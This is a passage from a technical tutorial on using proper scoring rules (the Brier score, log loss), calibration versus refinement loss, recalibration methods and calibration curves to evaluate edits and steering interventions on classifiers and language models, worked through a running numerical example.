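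Per unit of probability, the weight in log loss is lowest at 0.5, where it is 4, and rises to 11 at 0.9, 101 at 0.99 and 1,001 at 0.999. But interventions usually act on logits, and a step of one logit covers little probability near 0 or 1. Measured per logit, the weight in log loss is 1 everywhere, while the weight in the Brier score falls from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. An edit that changes only logits that are already extreme can therefore barely change the Brier score.

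*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language models whose providers hide the probabilities but let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Adding −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit for "positive" makes the model answer "positive" exactly when its original probability is at least t, if it always gives the higher-scoring of two permitted answers. One such query is enough to compute L_t. If the evaluator draws t at random for each input and multiplies L_t by w(t), the average is an unbiased estimate of the score.

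The random thresholds add noise. Plaud and colleagues show that the added variance per input is at most 1/3 for the Brier score. For log loss with uniformly drawn thresholds, it is 1/p − 1 − (ln p)², where p is the probability of the true class. This is about 78 at p = 0.01 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Even the Brier estimate is too noisy for measuring small effects. With the 1,000 inputs of the running example, the random thresholds alone would contribute a standard error of about 0.007, nearly as large as the change that the scaling edit causes.

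### Scoring the running example

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 0.1200 | 0.395 |
| Scaling edit | 84% | 0.1279 | 0.500 |
| Clamping edit | 84% | 0.1344 | 0.440 |

The original model's expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on each of the 800 inputs at 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on each of the 200 at 0.6 or 0.4. The average is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.12. The scaling edit adds the average squared distance between the new probabilities and the true frequencies, which is 0.8 × 0.0878² + 0.2 × 0.0923² = 0.0079.

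Both edits worsened both scores, but which edit did more harm depends on the score. The clamping edit raised the Brier score more (0.0144 versus 0.0079), while the scaling edit raised log loss more (0.105 versus 0.045). The average loss at individual thresholds explains why the two scores rank the edits differently.

| Threshold | Original | Scaling edit | Clamping edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
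| 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.080 |
| 0.87 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.065 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

(The example is symmetric, so a threshold of 0.05 has the same losses as 0.95, and so on.)

The scaling edit adds most of its loss at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.988. Someone with a threshold of 0.95 would rightly have acted on none of the original predictions, but acts on 400 inputs after the edit. Of these, 40 are negative, and each of those mistakes adds a loss of 0.95. The clamping edit adds its loss at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. It raises the 100 inputs at 0.6 to 0.84, so someone with a threshold of 0.75 now acts on them too. It also lowers the 400 inputs at 0.9 to 0.84, so someone with a threshold of 0.87 now misses them.

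The extra loss, summed over all thresholds with equal weights, is 0.0039 for the scaling edit and 0.0072 for the clamping edit. The Brier score doubles both figures. Log loss uses weights between 11 and 83 where most of the scaling edit's extra loss occurs, and between 4 and 11 where the clamping edit's occurs. On average, these weights multiply the scaling edit's extra loss by about 27 and the clamping edit's by about 6, so the scaling edit is the worse of the two under log loss.

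Neither ranking is the correct one in general. If the model's users will act only on near-certain predictions, the scaling edit is worse for them. If they act at moderate probabilities, the clamping edit is worse. (The scaling edit is also reversible, since halving the logits undoes it, but that concerns the split of a score into calibration and refinement.)

### Choosing a rule in practice

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few inputs can dominate the average. If an edited classifier gives the true class a probability of 10⁻¹² on one input out of 1,000, that input has a log loss of 27.6 nats. It adds 0.028 nats to the average, more than a quarter of the scaling edit's effect. The same input adds at most 0.001 to the average Brier score.

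If a model gives the true label of even one input a probability of exactly zero, the average log loss is infinite. Many programs prevent this by clipping probabilities to the range from ε to 1 − ε. The choice of ε affects the result, because such an input has a loss of 16.1 nats if ε is 10⁻⁷ and 34.5 nats if ε is 10⁻¹⁵. Clipped log loss is still proper but not strictly proper, since all forecasts below ε get the same score. Evaluators can usually avoid clipping by computing the loss directly from the logit z, as ln(1 + e^(−z)) for an input with a positive label. This loss stays finite even when the probability would round to zero. Where clipping is unavoidable, the evaluator should report ε and the number of inputs it affected.

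Bounded rules are also easier to reason about. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts with small miscalibration under the Brier score also have small miscalibration under every bounded proper rule. Log loss is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it. For example, always forecasting 0 for an event that happens one time in a thousand scores only 0.000001 worse than the best constant forecast under the Brier score, but infinitely worse under log loss. Such a large penalty may be appropriate in some uses, such as when a safety monitor declares a dangerous outcome impossible.

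With many classes, log loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Gneiting and Raftery cite Bernardo's theorem that, under regularity conditions, logarithmic scores are the only proper scores with this property for density forecasts. The many-class Brier score is the sum over classes of (p_j − y_j)², where y_j is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, this sum is twice the two-class Brier score, and some programs divide it by the number of classes, so published Brier scores are often not comparable.

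Suppose a model gives the true token a probability of 0.3. Its log loss is 1.20 however it distributes the other 0.7. Its Brier score is 0.98 if a single wrong token gets all of the 0.7, and 0.56 if seven wrong tokens get 0.1 each. An edit that moves probability from one wrong token to another can therefore change the Brier score but not the log loss.

For next-token prediction, log loss is usually the better choice, because true tokens often have low probabilities. If an edit lowers the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, log loss rises by 4.6 nats, while the true token's term in the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 1.000.

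Rare classes raise the same problem. Suppose a condition affects 1% of inputs and a model gives every input a probability of 0.01. An edit then lowers this probability to 0.001, which understates the risk tenfold. The Brier score rises by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998, while log loss rises by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. People who care about a rare condition tend to use low decision thresholds, and log loss gives far more weight to errors in that range than the Brier score does.

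A test set may also overrepresent the rare class. Flores and colleagues discuss medical classifiers developed on data that is more balanced than the patient population, and correct for this by multiplying the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new class odds to the old. A prediction of 0.9 from a balanced dataset has odds of 9 to 1. If the condition affects 1% of patients, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 0.083. The evaluator should then weight the test inputs so that each class counts in proportion to its real frequency. The correction assumes that the inputs within each class look the same in both settings, which seems doubtful when researchers wrote the balanced set by hand.

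Some evaluators divide a score by that of a simple reference forecast, such as the base rate, to make it comparable across datasets. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting skill scores are generally improper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the problem vanishes as the number of forecasts grows. A before-and-after comparison on the same inputs doesn't need a reference forecast, because the difference between the two average scores is enough.

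### Forecasts with the wrong top class

A forecast whose top class is wrong can get a better proper score than one whose top class is right. Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024), in *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, give an example with three classes, the second of which is true. Forecast A, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), is narrowly right and forecast B, (0.51, 0.49, 0), is narrowly wrong, but B has the better Brier score (0.520 against 0.653) and the better log loss (0.71 against 1.08). Ahmadian and colleagues argue that every correct prediction should score better than every incorrect one, a property they call superiority. They obtain it by adding a fixed penalty to each misclassification. With k classes, the penalty is (k − 1)/k for the Brier score and ln k for log loss.

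Ahmadian (2026) works out how large the penalty has to be. A correct prediction can have a Brier score of up to (k − 1)/k, when all classes are nearly tied. An incorrect one can score as low as 1/2, when the true class and one wrong class each have nearly half the probability. The penalty must be at least the difference, (k − 2)/(2k). With three classes this is 1/6, a quarter of the 2/3 that the earlier paper used. For log loss the difference is ln(k/2). Both differences are zero for two classes, so on a yes-or-no question a wrong prediction never scores better than a right one under either rule.

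The penalty is a multiple of 0-1 loss, which is proper, so adding it to a strictly proper score gives another strictly proper score. Ties need the same care as before. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the code counts every tie as correct, adding any penalty above 0.093 to the Brier score makes a uniform forecast score better than an honest one.

There is little evidence that the penalties help. Ahmadian and colleagues report that choosing models with the penalized scores leads to better F1 scores, which are based on counts of right and wrong decisions. But Ahmadian (2026) found that the code for their penalized Brier score divided the score by the number of classes without dividing the penalty. With 13 classes, the effective penalty was 12, when 0.423 would have been enough. The score therefore did little more than count errors, so it would be expected to favor models with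 few errors. In new tests on image datasets with ten classes, the average F1 score rose with the penalty, but noise could explain the increase, and a dataset with 47 classes did not show the same rise.

For measuring interventions, the penalty has the same problem as accuracy, because an edit that moves a prediction from 0.51 to 0.49 would make the score jump. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, superiority under log loss requires a penalty of about 10.1 nats on every token that the model fails to rank first, which would be much larger than ordinary changes in log loss.

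The penalty also guarantees only the order of individual predictions, not of averages. Suppose one model gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on every yes-or-no question, and another gives it 0.99 on 90% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. The first model has higher accuracy (100% versus 90%) but a worse log loss (0.67 versus 0.10). Someone who needs both decisions and probabilities should report accuracy or the flip rate next to the proper score instead of combining them in one number.

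### Whether the choice of rule is arbitrary

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) object in *U-Calibration* that there are infinitely many proper rules and no clear way to choose among them. They also prove that forecasts optimized for a single rule, such as the Brier score, can serve some decision-makers badly. In the running example, for instance, the edit with the better Brier score is worse for anyone with a threshold of 0.95.

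Foster and Hart partly answer the question of which rule to choose. Every decision problem produces its own proper rule, in which the loss is what a person loses by taking the action that looks best given the forecast. Someone who knows which decisions a model will support can derive the rule from them. The choice is arbitrary only when the decisions are unknown, as they are for most general-purpose language models. Proper rules can disagree even when forecasts are calibrated. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters that the Brier score and another bounded rule, the spherical score, rank differently.

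Kleinberg and colleagues propose considering all the rules together. They define regret under a given rule as the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss from always forecasting the base rate. U-calibration error is the largest regret under any bounded proper rule. For two classes, the largest regret under any single threshold loss, suitably scaled, is within a factor of two of the U-calibration error.

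This measure compares a model's forecasts with the base rate. It was not designed to compare a model with its edited version, and it would miss the harm from one of the two edits here. The scaling edit has positive regret at thresholds between 0.9 and 0.988, reaching 0.035 per input. The clamping edit makes the classifier worse for many users but has no positive regret, because its forecasts are calibrated, and calibrated forecasts never do worse than the base rate under a proper rule.

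Comparing the edited model with the original at every threshold avoids this problem. Flores and colleagues mention Murphy diagrams, which plot average loss against the threshold and can show both models' curves on the same axes. If the edited model's loss is at least as high at every threshold, no proper rule can show an improvement, because each proper rule is a weighted sum of these losses. Both edits in the running example meet this condition, so the conclusion that neither improved the classifier doesn't depend on the choice of rule. Only the ranking of the two edits depends on it, because their curves cross.

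The test is less conclusive with more than two classes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts can be well calibrated for each class separately and still have a large U-calibration error overall. They also prove that with four or more classes, no family of simple rules with finitely many parameters generates all proper scoring rules, the way the threshold losses do for two classes. An evaluator can still reduce a language model's output to two answers of interest and draw the curves for those. To score the full distribution over tokens, the evaluator has to pick a rule, and should do so before seeing which one makes the edit look better.

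## Telling lost calibration from lost information

Both edits in the running example worsen the Brier score and log loss, but only the scaling edit can be undone from the edited model's output. It assigns the wrong probabilities to the same four groups of inputs, and halving the logits restores the original ones. The clamping edit merges groups that the original model kept apart, and the edited model's output doesn't contain the information needed to separate them again. A single score can't distinguish these two kinds of damage, but every expected proper score is the sum of a calibration loss, which recalibration can remove, and a refinement loss, which it can't.

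### Splitting the Brier score

Take all the inputs that get the same prediction s, and let c be the share of them that are positive. Their average Brier score is

(s − c)² + c(1 − c),

by the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is strictly proper. Now average over all inputs, writing S for an input's prediction and C for the frequency of positives among the inputs with that prediction:

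Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of C(1 − C).

The average of (S − C)² is the calibration loss, which is zero only if every prediction equals the observed frequency. The average of C(1 − C) is the refinement loss. It depends on which inputs the model groups together, not on the probability it gives each group. It is zero if every group is all positive or all negative, and highest if every group has the same share of positives.

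The original classifier is calibrated, so its Brier score of 0.1200 is all refinement loss. The scaling edit keeps the four groups and changes only their predicted probabilities, so refinement loss stays at 0.1200 and the extra 0.0079 is calibration loss. The clamping edit leaves two calibrated groups, at 0.84 and 0.16, so it has no calibration loss, but its refinement loss rises to 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344.

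Refinement loss also ignores the direction of the predictions. An edit that reversed the sign of every logit would cut accuracy from 84% to 16% and raise the Brier score to 0.64. Refinement loss would stay at 0.1200, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, trace this split to Sanders (1963) and a version with three terms to Murphy (1973). Let ȳ be the share of positives among all inputs. Since the average of C is ȳ, the refinement loss equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the average of (C − ȳ)². Murphy's version is therefore

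Brier score = average of (S − C)² − average of (C − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ),

and its terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration loss under another name, so, confusingly, low reliability is good. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the model.

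Refinement loss is uncertainty minus resolution. When the original and edited models are tested on the same inputs, uncertainty is the same for both, so any rise in refinement loss equals the fall in resolution. In the running example, uncertainty is 0.25, and the clamping edit lowers resolution from 0.1300 to 0.1156. If the test sets differ, refinement loss can change just because the base rate did.

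Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, scored 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from a leading European weather model. The model's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. But its calibration loss was 0.066, so with perfect recalibration it would have scored 0.200. A statistically corrected version of the forecasts had a better Brier score (0.232) and a much lower calibration loss (0.018), but its resolution was also lower (0.030, compared with 0.044). After recalibration it would have scored 0.214, worse than the uncorrected model. The correction may therefore have improved the total score while losing information, although with only 86 days the difference in resolution could easily be noise.

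### The split for any proper score

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives the same split for every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes. DeGroot and Fienberg had already done so for two classes in 1982. The expected loss L(s; c) is the divergence d(s, c) plus e(c) = L(c; c), the expected loss of an honest forecast, which Bröcker calls the entropy. Averaging over the predictions gives

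expected score = average of d(S, C) + average of e(C).

These are again the calibration loss and the refinement loss. The three-term version comes from splitting the refinement loss, which is the average of e(C). The expected loss of a fixed forecast is linear in the true probability, so always forecasting ȳ has an average loss of e(ȳ). That loss also equals the average of d(ȳ, C) plus the average of e(C). The refinement loss is therefore e(ȳ) minus the average of d(ȳ, C), or uncertainty minus resolution.

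For log loss, the refinement loss is the conditional entropy of the label given the prediction, and resolution is the mutual information between prediction and label. In the running example, the original predictions carry 0.298 nats of information about the label, and the clamped ones carry 0.253, or 15% less.

| Version | Brier: calibration loss | Brier: refinement loss | Log loss: calibration loss | Log loss: refinement loss |
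|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.1200 | 0 | 0.395 |
| Scaling edit | 0.0079 | 0.1200 | 0.105 | 0.395 |
| Clamping edit | 0 | 0.1344 | 0 | 0.440 |

Bröcker also proves that if one forecast is a function of another, the first can't have more resolution than the second. Both edits here are functions of the original prediction, so neither could have lowered the refinement loss. But most real interventions act on the representation and can give different predictions to two inputs that originally had the same one, so they can raise or lower the refinement loss. For example, ablating a misleading feature might lower it.

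### Different inputs with the same prediction

A calibrated prediction is right on average for the inputs that receive it, but it may be wrong for each of them. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people. Everyone in one half of the group might have cancer, but only 20% of the other half. The group's rate is then 60%, as predicted, but each person's prediction is off by 0.4 from the rate in their half.

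This error is the grouping loss. If Q is an input's true probability given everything in the input, the grouping loss is the average of d(C, Q), which is (C − Q)² for the Brier score. In the cancer example it is 0.4² = 0.16. The refinement loss there is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the other 0.08 is irreducible, because even a perfect model could not predict which people in the 20% group have cancer. A calibration curve compares only S with C, so it can't show grouping loss. In this example, the curve would be a single point on the diagonal.

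An edit to the model can't change the irreducible loss, which depends only on the inputs and their labels. Any rise in refinement loss is therefore a rise in grouping loss. In the running example, the 500 inputs with a clamped prediction of 0.84 include 400 with a frequency of 0.9 and 100 with a frequency of 0.6. The variance of these frequencies around 0.84 is 0.8 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0144, which is the amount the edit added to the Brier score.

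The original classifier may have grouping loss too. Its 400 inputs at 0.9 could be 360 certain positives and 40 certain negatives that a better model would tell apart. Predictions and labels alone can't show whether they are. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by dividing inputs with similar predictions into regions according to their features and measuring how much the frequency of positives varies between regions. The result is only a lower bound because it misses variation within regions. Treating similar predictions as equal inflates the estimate, so they subtract a correction. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, particularly on data unlike the training data.

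Someone evaluating an edit already has the original model's predictions, which provide a good way to divide the inputs. Dividing the clamped groups this way recovers the full 0.0144. On real data, chance differences between small regions bias the simple estimate upward, so it needs a correction or fresh data.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, describe grouping loss as the loss from compressing an input into a prediction. They prove a chain rule under which each further compression adds a loss. A network first compresses the input into a representation and then into a logit, so the grouping loss is the sum of the losses at the two steps. A retrained probe can repair only the loss at the second step, because it reads the representation.

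A test of the split between calibration loss and grouping loss used simulated data with two features and known true probabilities. Recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero for all three models tested but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. A model that used both features had much less grouping loss than a model that used one. Rounding the predictions to a few values, which is similar to the clamping edit but milder, increased the grouping loss.

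### Recalibrate and score again

Real networks give almost every input a different prediction. Grouping inputs by equal predictions therefore puts each input in its own group, where the frequency of positives is 0 or 1, so the estimated refinement loss is zero. Binning the predictions avoids this, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins.

Berta and colleagues prove a result that suggests another method. The refinement loss of a model is the lowest expected score that any function of its predictions can reach, and the function that reaches it replaces each prediction s with the true frequency c. The calibration loss is the resulting improvement. An evaluator can therefore estimate both by fitting a recalibration and measuring how much it helps. For an edited model, the steps are:

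1. Score the original and the edited model on a labelled test set.
2. Run both models on separate labelled inputs, and fit one recalibration to each model's predictions.
3. Apply the recalibrations to the test predictions and score both models again.
4. Take the difference between the two recalibrated scores as the change in refinement loss. The rest of the original difference is the change in calibration loss.

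Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a fitted number T, completely reverses the scaling edit. The fitted T is 2, which returns the Brier score from 0.1279 to 0.1200. For the clamping edit, the best T is 1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. More flexible methods do no better, because any function of the output gives all 500 inputs at 0.84 the same value, and 0.84 is already the best value.

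Recalibrating the original model is also important. Suppose the original were the overconfident classifier that the scaling edit produces, with a log loss of 0.500. Clamping its logits would lower the log loss to 0.440, which looks like an improvement. But after recalibration, the original would score 0.395 and the clamped model would still score 0.440. The edit would have removed 0.105 nats of calibration loss and added 0.045 nats of refinement loss.

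Loss that remains after recalibration could also mean that the recalibration method was too restricted. Suppose a steering vector raises every logit in the running example by 1. No information is lost, since subtracting 1 restores the original predictions, but log loss rises from 0.395 to 0.455. The best temperature, about 1.2, lowers it only to 0.450. Someone who used temperature scaling alone would wrongly conclude that the steering had destroyed information. If an edit flips the sign of every logit, even a method that can fit any increasing function can do no better than predict 0.5 for everything. This gives a Brier score of 0.25, although the refinement loss is still 0.1200. Such reversals are rare, but in Laubrock's test, one base model ranked true and false negated statements the wrong way round.

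A practical check is to fit two recalibrations, one more flexible than the other. If the more flexible one scores clearly better on the test set, the simpler one was too restricted. If their scores are similar, lost information is the more likely explanation, though both could share a restriction, such as never reversing the order of the predictions.

### Choosing a recalibration method

| Method | New logit or probability | What it can't repair |
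|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | Shifts, reversals and more complex distortions |
| Platt scaling | az + b | Distortions that aren't a straight line in the logit |
| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing function of the prediction | Reversals |

Temperature scaling never changes a model's top answer, and because it is one-to-one, it leaves the refinement loss unchanged. Any improvement in expected log loss must therefore come from calibration, as Plaud and colleagues point out. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling is enough to remove the calibration loss entirely in one idealized case, a linear classifier on two equally common classes whose Gaussian inputs are centred symmetrically and have equal covariance. In this case the refinement loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, and some rescaling of w removes the calibration loss. They note that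 unbalanced classes also require an intercept, as in Platt scaling.

Temperature scaling failed in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave. The models were ensembles of decision trees, trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models, and Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst. The audit attributes temperature scaling's failure to predictions that cluster around two values. Its lack of an intercept may also have contributed, since giving a class extra weight shifts the logits towards that class.

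Platt scaling needs little data. In large samples, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) nats of log loss on new inputs, where n is the number of inputs used for fitting, if the method can represent the right function. With 500 inputs, Platt scaling's two parameters add about 0.002 nats, far less than the 0.045 nats from the clamping edit.

Isotonic regression needs more data. It sorts the inputs by prediction and, wherever a group has a lower frequency of positives than the group before it, merges the two and assigns both their average. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the error in the estimated frequencies shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) if the model makes only a few distinct predictions, but in proportion to n^(−1/3) if the predictions are continuous. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data in the first case and eight times as much in the second. *Condition-Stratified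 Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) also warns that isotonic regression has greater variance when the calibration set is small.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a version of Murphy's formula that uses isotonic regression instead of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues favor isotonic regression for the split because it has no settings to choose and never produces a negative term. But the terms are never negative because they fit the recalibration on the same data they score. Such a fit can't make the score worse, even when the apparent improvement is noise, so it tends to overstate the calibration loss and understate the refinement loss. On held-out data the improvement can be negative, which is a sign of overfitting.

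The overfitting does more harm when the score is log loss. Thirty inputs with a true probability of 0.02 contain no positives more than half the time. If that happens to the thirty lowest predictions in the calibration set, isotonic regression gives them a probability of exactly 0, and one positive test input in that range then makes the log loss infinite. On a German credit dataset, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that a flexible monotone recalibration improved a logistic regression's log loss from 0.73 to 0.55 but worsened a random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63, while the forest's Brier score stayed at 0.17. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), isotonic regression was the worst method for log loss on a benchmark with many classes.

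*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of recalibration methods, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. It ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score on test data, which also penalizes methods that lose information. For example, predicting the base rate for every input removes nearly all calibration loss but also removes all resolution. Smooth methods generally beat those that produce steps, including isotonic regression. Platt scaling came first on two-class image tasks when applied to logits, but it made many models of tabular data worse when applied directly to probabilities, as in a popular software library. The comparison includes no language models and no deliberately edited models.

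For edits to a two-class output, Platt scaling on the logits is a sensible default because it covers both rescaling and the constant shifts that steering can cause. Isotonic regression, scored with the Brier score, is a good second check if a few thousand labelled inputs are available. With many classes, flexible methods quickly become impractical. Matrix scaling, which mixes all the logits, has k(k + 1) parameters for k classes, or about 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary. In *CalArena*, its plain form did little better than temperature scaling, which has one parameter.

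### Repairing the model in deployment

If an edit has added only calibration loss, the damage is easy to repair. The operator of the scaled classifier can divide its logits by 2, without retraining the model or removing the edit. A user who acts only above 0.95 can instead raise the threshold to 0.997, which selects the same inputs as 0.95 did before the edit. The repair is possible even when the probabilities are hidden, since Plaud and colleagues show how to fit a temperature from one yes-or-no query per input.

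A temperature fitted at one steering strength may be wrong at another strength or for a different population of inputs, so the operator needs fresh labelled data when either changes.

Refinement loss is harder to fix than calibration loss. No new threshold or recalibration removes the extra loss that the clamping edit causes for a user who acts above 0.75. The operator has to weaken the edit, apply it to fewer inputs, or read the information from elsewhere in the network, if it is still there. But if the edit was meant to remove information and only calibration loss rises, the edit has failed.

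The distinction also affects which edit to choose. Berta and colleagues (2025) found that calibration loss and refinement loss reach their minimum at different points in training, so they propose stopping when validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrating the final model. This gave a lower test log loss than ordinary early stopping on image datasets and on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, though the results on smaller datasets were less clear. They did not test interventions, but the same reasoning applies to choosing a steering strength. If the operator can recalibrate before deployment, the best setting among those that achieve the intended effect is the one with the lowest score after recalibration, even if its raw score is worse.

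## Drawing and reading calibration curves

Calibration loss is an average, so it doesn't show which predictions are wrong or in which direction. A steering vector that pushes every input towards "positive" and an edit that makes every prediction too extreme can have the same calibration loss but need different fixes. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so it can show which problem is present.

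### Drawing the curve before and after an edit

1. Run the original and the edited model on the same labelled inputs.
2. Choose which probability to plot. It can be the probability of the positive class, to compare with the share of positives, or the probability of the predicted class (the top-class confidence), to compare with the share of correct predictions.
3. Sort each model's predictions into bins, or smooth them.
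4. For each bin, plot the observed frequency against the average prediction, with an interval around it.
5. Put both curves on the same axes as the diagonal, where a calibrated model's points would lie, and add a histogram of each model's predictions.

Many plots put each point at the centre of its bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends plotting each point at the bin's average prediction instead, because predictions may cluster at one end of a bin. For example, after the scaling edit, 400 inputs have a prediction of 0.988 and an observed frequency of 0.9. Plotting their point at 0.95, the centre of the 0.9 to 1 bin, would make the gap look like 0.05 instead of 0.088.

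When a model makes only a few distinct predictions, each value should have its own group. Having few distinct values is common when a language model outputs its confidence as text. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values on a sentiment dataset, and exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

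The standard error of an observed frequency f in a bin of n inputs is √(f(1 − f)/n). The 400 inputs with a predicted probability of 0.988 have an observed frequency of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.015. The 100 inputs with a predicted probability of 0.692 have an observed frequency of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.049. The gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency are almost equal (0.088 and 0.092), but the first is nearly six standard errors and the second is less than two.

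An alternative is to draw a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated model's curve would stray by chance. You can compute it by repeatedly drawing inputs at random with replacement, giving each a positive label with probability equal to its prediction, and recomputing the curve. The band covers the middle 90% of the resulting values at each prediction. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this a consistency band, as distinct from a confidence band, which lies around the estimated curve. Both kinds assume independent inputs, so they are too narrow if, for example, the test set contains five paraphrases of each question.

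The clamping edit's curve has two points, both on the diagonal, and looks as good as the original model's curve, which has four. Only the histogram shows that the edit reduced four predicted values to two. Lane also describes a grouping diagram, which divides the inputs in each bin into two groups and plots both. If the evaluator forms the groups from the original model's predictions, the clamped point at 0.84 splits into one at 0.9 and one at 0.6.

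### Recognising the common distortions

The running example can show four distortions. The table gives the new predictions for the groups that the original model placed at 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Those four values are still the groups' observed frequencies.

| Distortion | Edit | New predictions | Class-probability curve | Top-class confidence curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Double every logit | 0.988, 0.692, 0.308, 0.012 | Too flat: frequencies are closer to 0.5 than predictions | Below the diagonal |
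| Underconfidence | Halve every logit | 0.75, 0.55, 0.45, 0.25 | Too steep: frequencies are further from 0.5 than predictions | Above the diagonal |
| Shift towards "positive" | Add 1 to every logit | 0.961, 0.803, 0.644, 0.232 | Below the diagonal everywhere | Below it for inputs classed as positive, above it for the rest |
| Distortion in the middle | Move 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | On the diagonal at both ends but not between | On the diagonal at 0.9, below it at 0.8 |

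For predictions below 0.5, overconfidence puts a point above the diagonal on the class-probability curve but below it on the confidence curve. After the scaling edit, for example, one group has a predicted probability of 0.308 and a frequency of 0.4, so its point lies above the diagonal on the class-probability curve. The model is overconfident on this group. It predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.692 but is right only 60% of the time, so the group lies below the diagonal on the confidence curve. A class-probability curve that lies below the diagonal everywhere therefore indicates a shift towards the positive class, not general overconfidence.

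A shift is much harder to recognise on the confidence curve. In the example, the confidences in increasing order are 0.644, 0.768, 0.803 and 0.961, and the shares of correct predictions are 40%, 90%, 60% and 90%. On real data, this zigzag would be easy to mistake for noise. The average confidence, 0.836, is also close to the accuracy, 0.82. The class-probability curve makes the shift obvious, because the average prediction is 0.622 and only half the inputs are positive. It is therefore the better choice for edits that may favour one answer, as steering often does.

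With more than two classes, the top-class curve is the most common, according to Lane. Class-wise curves compare each class against all the others, which prevents an overestimate for one class from cancelling an underestimate for another. If an edit is supposed to affect a particular class, that class needs its own curve.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), on fast decision-making models, describes underconfidence as less common than overconfidence. Underconfidence can occur after aggressive temperature scaling or in distilled models, which learn to imitate larger models. The guide suggests Platt scaling for a shifted or tilted curve, but this can't correct a distortion confined to the middle of the curve.

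### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average distance between its points and the diagonal. In the notation of *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), bin k contains n_k inputs, with an average prediction of p̄_k and an average label of ȳ_k. For N inputs in total,

ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N)·|ȳ_k − p̄_k|.

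The confidence version uses the average confidence in place of p̄_k and the share of correct predictions in place of ȳ_k. Researchers often don't specify in their papers which version they used, though the values can differ.

The original classifier in the running example has an ECE of 0. After the scaling edit, 800 inputs have a gap of 0.0878 and 200 have a gap of 0.0923, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.0878 + 0.2 × 0.0923 = 0.089. Both versions of ECE agree here. After the clamping edit, ECE is again 0, even though the edit removed 15% of the information the predictions carried about the label.

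A model that ignores its input and always forecasts the base rate has an ECE of 0. ECE is therefore not a proper score, and an edit can lower it by destroying the model's ability to distinguish between inputs. Anyone who reports ECE should also report the Brier score or log loss.

When a model always states the same confidence, ECE only measures the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an on-device language model that nearly always stated a confidence close to 99%. Its ECE was 70.1 percentage points, which implies that about 29% of its answers were correct. The audit put more weight on the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 0.471, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

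### Bins, cancellation and small samples

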